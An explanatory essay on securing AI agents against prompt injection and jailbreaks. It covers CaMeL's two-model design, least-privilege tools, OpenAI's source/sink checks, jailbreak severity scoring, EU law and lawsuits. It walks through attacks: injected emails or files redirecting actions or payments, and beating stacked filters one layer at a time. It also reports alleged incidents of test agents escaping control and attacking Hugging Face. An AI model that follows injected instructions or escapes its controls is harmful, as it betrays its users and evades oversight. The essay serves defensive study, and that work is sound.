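Filters that are themselves language models are likely to share weaknesses with the model they guard. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such a filter makes attacks harder, because an attack has to work on two models. But they think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defenses depend on today's language models. Layers can also lack the same information. Three filters with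 no information about whether a user has permission to test a hospital's software could all misjudge the request for that reason.

How much work the layers add also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose each of three layers can be beaten by only one trick in 100, and the attacker can combine tricks freely. If every failure looks the same to him, he may have to try up to a million combinations. If he can tell which layer stopped him, he can beat them one at a time, in at most 300 tries. Anthropic tells Fable 5's users when a classifier has blocked a request. Honest users deserve to know, but the notice presumably also helps an attacker work out what stopped him.

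A different kind of defense, such as banning attackers' accounts, can help more than another filter. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. He is right if attackers can keep trying without penalty, since they would need only about 100 tries on average. But if each blocked try also carries a 10% chance that the company bans the account, an attacker will succeed with only about 9% of his accounts and will need about 11 accounts for one success. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a passport, but it hardly matters if an account takes a minute to open.

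### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The airline could build a refund tool that pays only to the card that bought the ticket, and have ordinary code keep a running total so that nobody gets back more than they paid. Even a passenger who completely fools the model then can't get more than her fare. The running total also stops her from gaming the system by splitting a claim.

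The check has to sit somewhere the model can't bypass it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts it in the operating system, using the small kernel whose code Klein, Heiser and colleagues proved correct. The agent runs in a compartment, and the kernel controls which functions it can call, even if an injected instruction changes what the model tries to do. The researchers also simulated the worst case, with a script that acts as an attacker in full control of the agent.

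Limiting access is not enough when a job requires dangerous access, as when an email assistant has to be able to send email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this rule to varying degrees, and each gives up some flexibility.

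The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Such an agent is immune to instructions hidden in those results, but it can do little more than match requests to actions on the list. A less restrictive design fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing her boss. A malicious calendar entry can then corrupt the email's contents but can't change who receives it.

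Another of the designs would have helped the Chevrolet dealer. The model first turns the customer's message into a database search for current offers, and the system then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. This removes any instructions in the message about how to answer, but it also removes anything else the customer said, such as that she has three children and a large dog.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests such checks in a system that splits an agent's work among a planner, a gate that applies the policy, an executor and an auditor. Each approval works only once, and only for the exact command the gate examined, so nobody can swap in a different command afterwards. In a test of 313 cases, the system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. That rate of wrongful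 denials might be tolerable for an office worker, but a nurse on a night shift probably shouldn't have to put up with it.

Designers can also ask a person to confirm risky actions, but this works only while the person is paying attention. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 200 days, after she has learned to click "yes" on some 10,000 harmless ones. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

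Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest asking the user for approval less often. Under their scheme, an agent can list calendar events after a basic check, needs a quick confirmation to move a file if untrusted data is involved, and needs strict checks and approval by more than one method to wire money. This saves the user's attention for the cases where it matters most, but someone has to sort every tool into the right tier, and an attacker will look for any placed in the wrong one.

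### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to add the separation between commands and data that language models lack. It improves on Willison's earlier two-model design, in which a privileged model can plan and use tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Willison explains CaMeL with a user who asks it to remind Bob of a meeting the next day, using the address in the latest email she received:

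1. The privileged model reads the request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: fetch the last email, find Bob's address in it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something with the form of an email address.
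4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because no step of the program forwards a mailbox. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning his own address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's tags and policy catch this substitution, which Willison's earlier design had no defense against.

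*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same division in formal terms. An injection into a two-model agent can't add an action to the plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. Secrets can also leak when tags follow only the data. If the plan does one thing when a private note contains a 1 and another when it doesn't, anyone who can see what the agent did learns whether the note contained a 1, even if the note never left the machine.

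### What CaMeL costs

The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL, under its strict policy, completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return. They add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large company may have to write and maintain policies for hundreds of tools.

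*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. When nobody attacked, CaMeL completed 67–71% of the tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

The policies added little protection on this test. In about two-thirds of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so the design nearly always defeated it without any policy. Even in the remaining third, CaMeL without policies resisted all 141 attacks with one model and 138 of 141 with another. *SPA* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different agent. Rules about data flow eliminated the last four successful attacks out of 949, but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

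The policies are still useful because they are meant to protect against attackers who adapt. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that results against fixed attacks are a poor guide to how a defense will hold up against adaptive ones. An attacker who knows that the policies are off will concentrate on causing wrong answers, such as a false address for Bob. But a company that loses half its agent's usefulness to the policies will be tempted to switch them off, especially if its own tests hardly ever show them doing anything.

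Some of the loss is avoidable. The same researchers built an agent that first practices its plan in an artificial world, where nothing can harm it, and can approve specific untrusted data for specific uses in advance. It completed 65–75% of the 16 banking tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

In both failures, the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file. The agent could not use any rule about data flow to distinguish the right file from the wrong one, because the user wanted the file's contents to determine where the money went. It could only refuse the task, ask someone, or judge whether the file looked suspicious.

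Planning ahead also gets harder as the work becomes less predictable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner must know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so someone has to document the formats, which takes a modest, one-time effort. Planning is harder for an agent that operates a desktop computer, since windows can open anywhere. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such an agent averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, because they had to allow for many things that might appear on the screen.

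### OpenAI's comparison with a human employee

OpenAI assumes that an agent will sometimes be deceived. Its March 2026 post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, says that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist persuades an employee to break the rules. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT, which looked like a routine office email and worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. Filters that sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary messages usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

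The post compares an agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. The company knows some customers will lie to her, so it trains her and also uses software that caps the refunds she can give and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position and building those.

ChatGPT's designers look for combinations of a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a web page is a source, and opening a link is a sink because the web address can contain private information, which whoever runs the site will receive. A mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission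 and tells the agent to find another way.

OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows about fail earlier because the model refuses. Safe Url lets the agent change its plans as it reads, which CaMeL largely forbids, so it should interfere less with ordinary work. But it also guarantees less, because it protects only against leaks. An attacker could still persuade the agent to recommend the wrong plumber, since that doesn't require sending out any secrets.

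Unlike employees, copies of an agent are identical, so a story that fools one may fool them all. Schneier calls this kind of failure a class break. Caps that would be adequate for one employee may therefore be much too generous for an agent, unless the company also limits the total for all of its copies.

### Finding and repairing flaws

A company that expects some attacks to succeed needs to hear about them quickly. Bounties pay outsiders to report what they find, and Anthropic opened a program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 when the model returned. A bounty changes the calculation at the start of this section because someone who finds a flaw can earn money by reporting it instead of exploiting it. Bounties work best for people who would rather be paid legally, and a company can't outbid a government that wants to keep a jailbreak for itself. Anthropic also said it was setting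 up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

Account monitoring catches some of the exploits that nobody reports, and developers can use each exploit they discover to retrain their defenses. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of learning about Amazon's technique. That is slow for an attack on a million users, but it may be fast enough for a technique that few people know about.

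Companies and researchers often disagree about how serious a reported exploit is. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said the model had given useful information about explosives, chemistry and other sensitive subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The two sides had no agreed scale for rating severity, so each could use its own.

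Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools do the same |
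| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | It works on many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get it? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work |

The sum of the four scores sets the initial level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use.

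Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component that a huge number of programs used. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help attackers can already get elsewhere makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but every score can fall while attackers as a whole get more help. If several companies release models that are equally useful to attackers and equally poorly guarded, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the others provide. The company that built the model may also score the jailbreak, and it has an obvious interest in a low number.

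### What the law can require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities, with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The Act does not require systems to be unbreakable, a standard that would ban nearly all AI systems.

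Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act doesn't require full resistance to attack. A provider can leave some risk in place if that risk is acceptable given the system's purpose and the state of the art. They also note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own mistakes than over other people's attacks.

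The reference to the state of the art means that the duty grows as defenses improve. But "appropriate" and "acceptable" are vague until technical standards define them. Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that judge creditworthiness or university applications, so it wouldn't apply to most chatbots. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

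On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case concerns agents that OpenAI was testing, rather than users who exploited a public product, but it raises the same question of what a company owes people when it can't guarantee control.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, ran them in a flawed test environment without proper oversight, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state further alleges that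 OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has since strengthened, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

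The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations very differently, but the orders for OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits are probably the greater threat.

### "Nothing is secure" as an excuse

A successful attack doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless, any more than a burglary shows that the owner left the door open. A company that has been attacked can therefore argue that the attack proves nothing against it because nothing is secure, and its conclusion is partly right.

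But it doesn't follow that the company had no duty to try. American judges often think about negligence with a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose better monitoring costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%. It prevents an average of $40,000 in losses a year, which is more than it costs. A company that skips it is therefore negligent under this rule, regardless of whether it could have eliminated the remaining 1% chance.

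A company also can't settle the matter by showing that everyone else has the same problem. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new precautions. A comparison with competitors can also count against an AI company. FAR.AI's fixed attacks broke Grok 4.5 in chemistry for about $100 but failed against two competitors, which made it hard to argue that nobody could have stopped them.

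The excuse is even weaker against some claims. Florida's suit against OpenAI in June, which concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective or unusually dangerous product however careful it was. Strict liability therefore gives a company a reason to count harm to others as its own cost. But it could also lead the company to withdraw a product that does far more good than harm, if the company has to pay for the harm and can't charge for all of the good.

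### When not to deploy

Sometimes none of these measures brings the risk low enough. Britain's NCSC advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. A designer can test for this by assuming that an attack has succeeded and working out what would happen next. An airline whose assistant is tricked into refunding the wrong passenger loses some money and can correct its records, but if an agent is tricked into changing the dose on an insulin pump, the patient may die before anyone reads the log.

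The case against deployment is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible, outsiders can supply text that the model reads, and nothing outside the model limits what it does. Changing any one of these conditions may be enough to make deployment acceptable. An agent that only suggests a dose for a doctor to enter is much safer than one that sets the dose itself, provided the doctor still thinks about each suggestion.

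Deployment also doesn't have to be all or nothing. When Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions, it in effect released Fable 5 to programmers and withheld it from biologists. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Its choice was reasonable if the classifier was hard enough to get around, but a block that a patient attacker can remove gives less protection than withholding the model. When the risk is a biological weapon, a developer who expects even one attacker to succeed should delay the release.

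The designer can leave the model out of many smaller jobs. A passenger who wants a refund needs to enter a booking number and a reason, and a web form handles that well. The airline can keep the assistant for questions about luggage.
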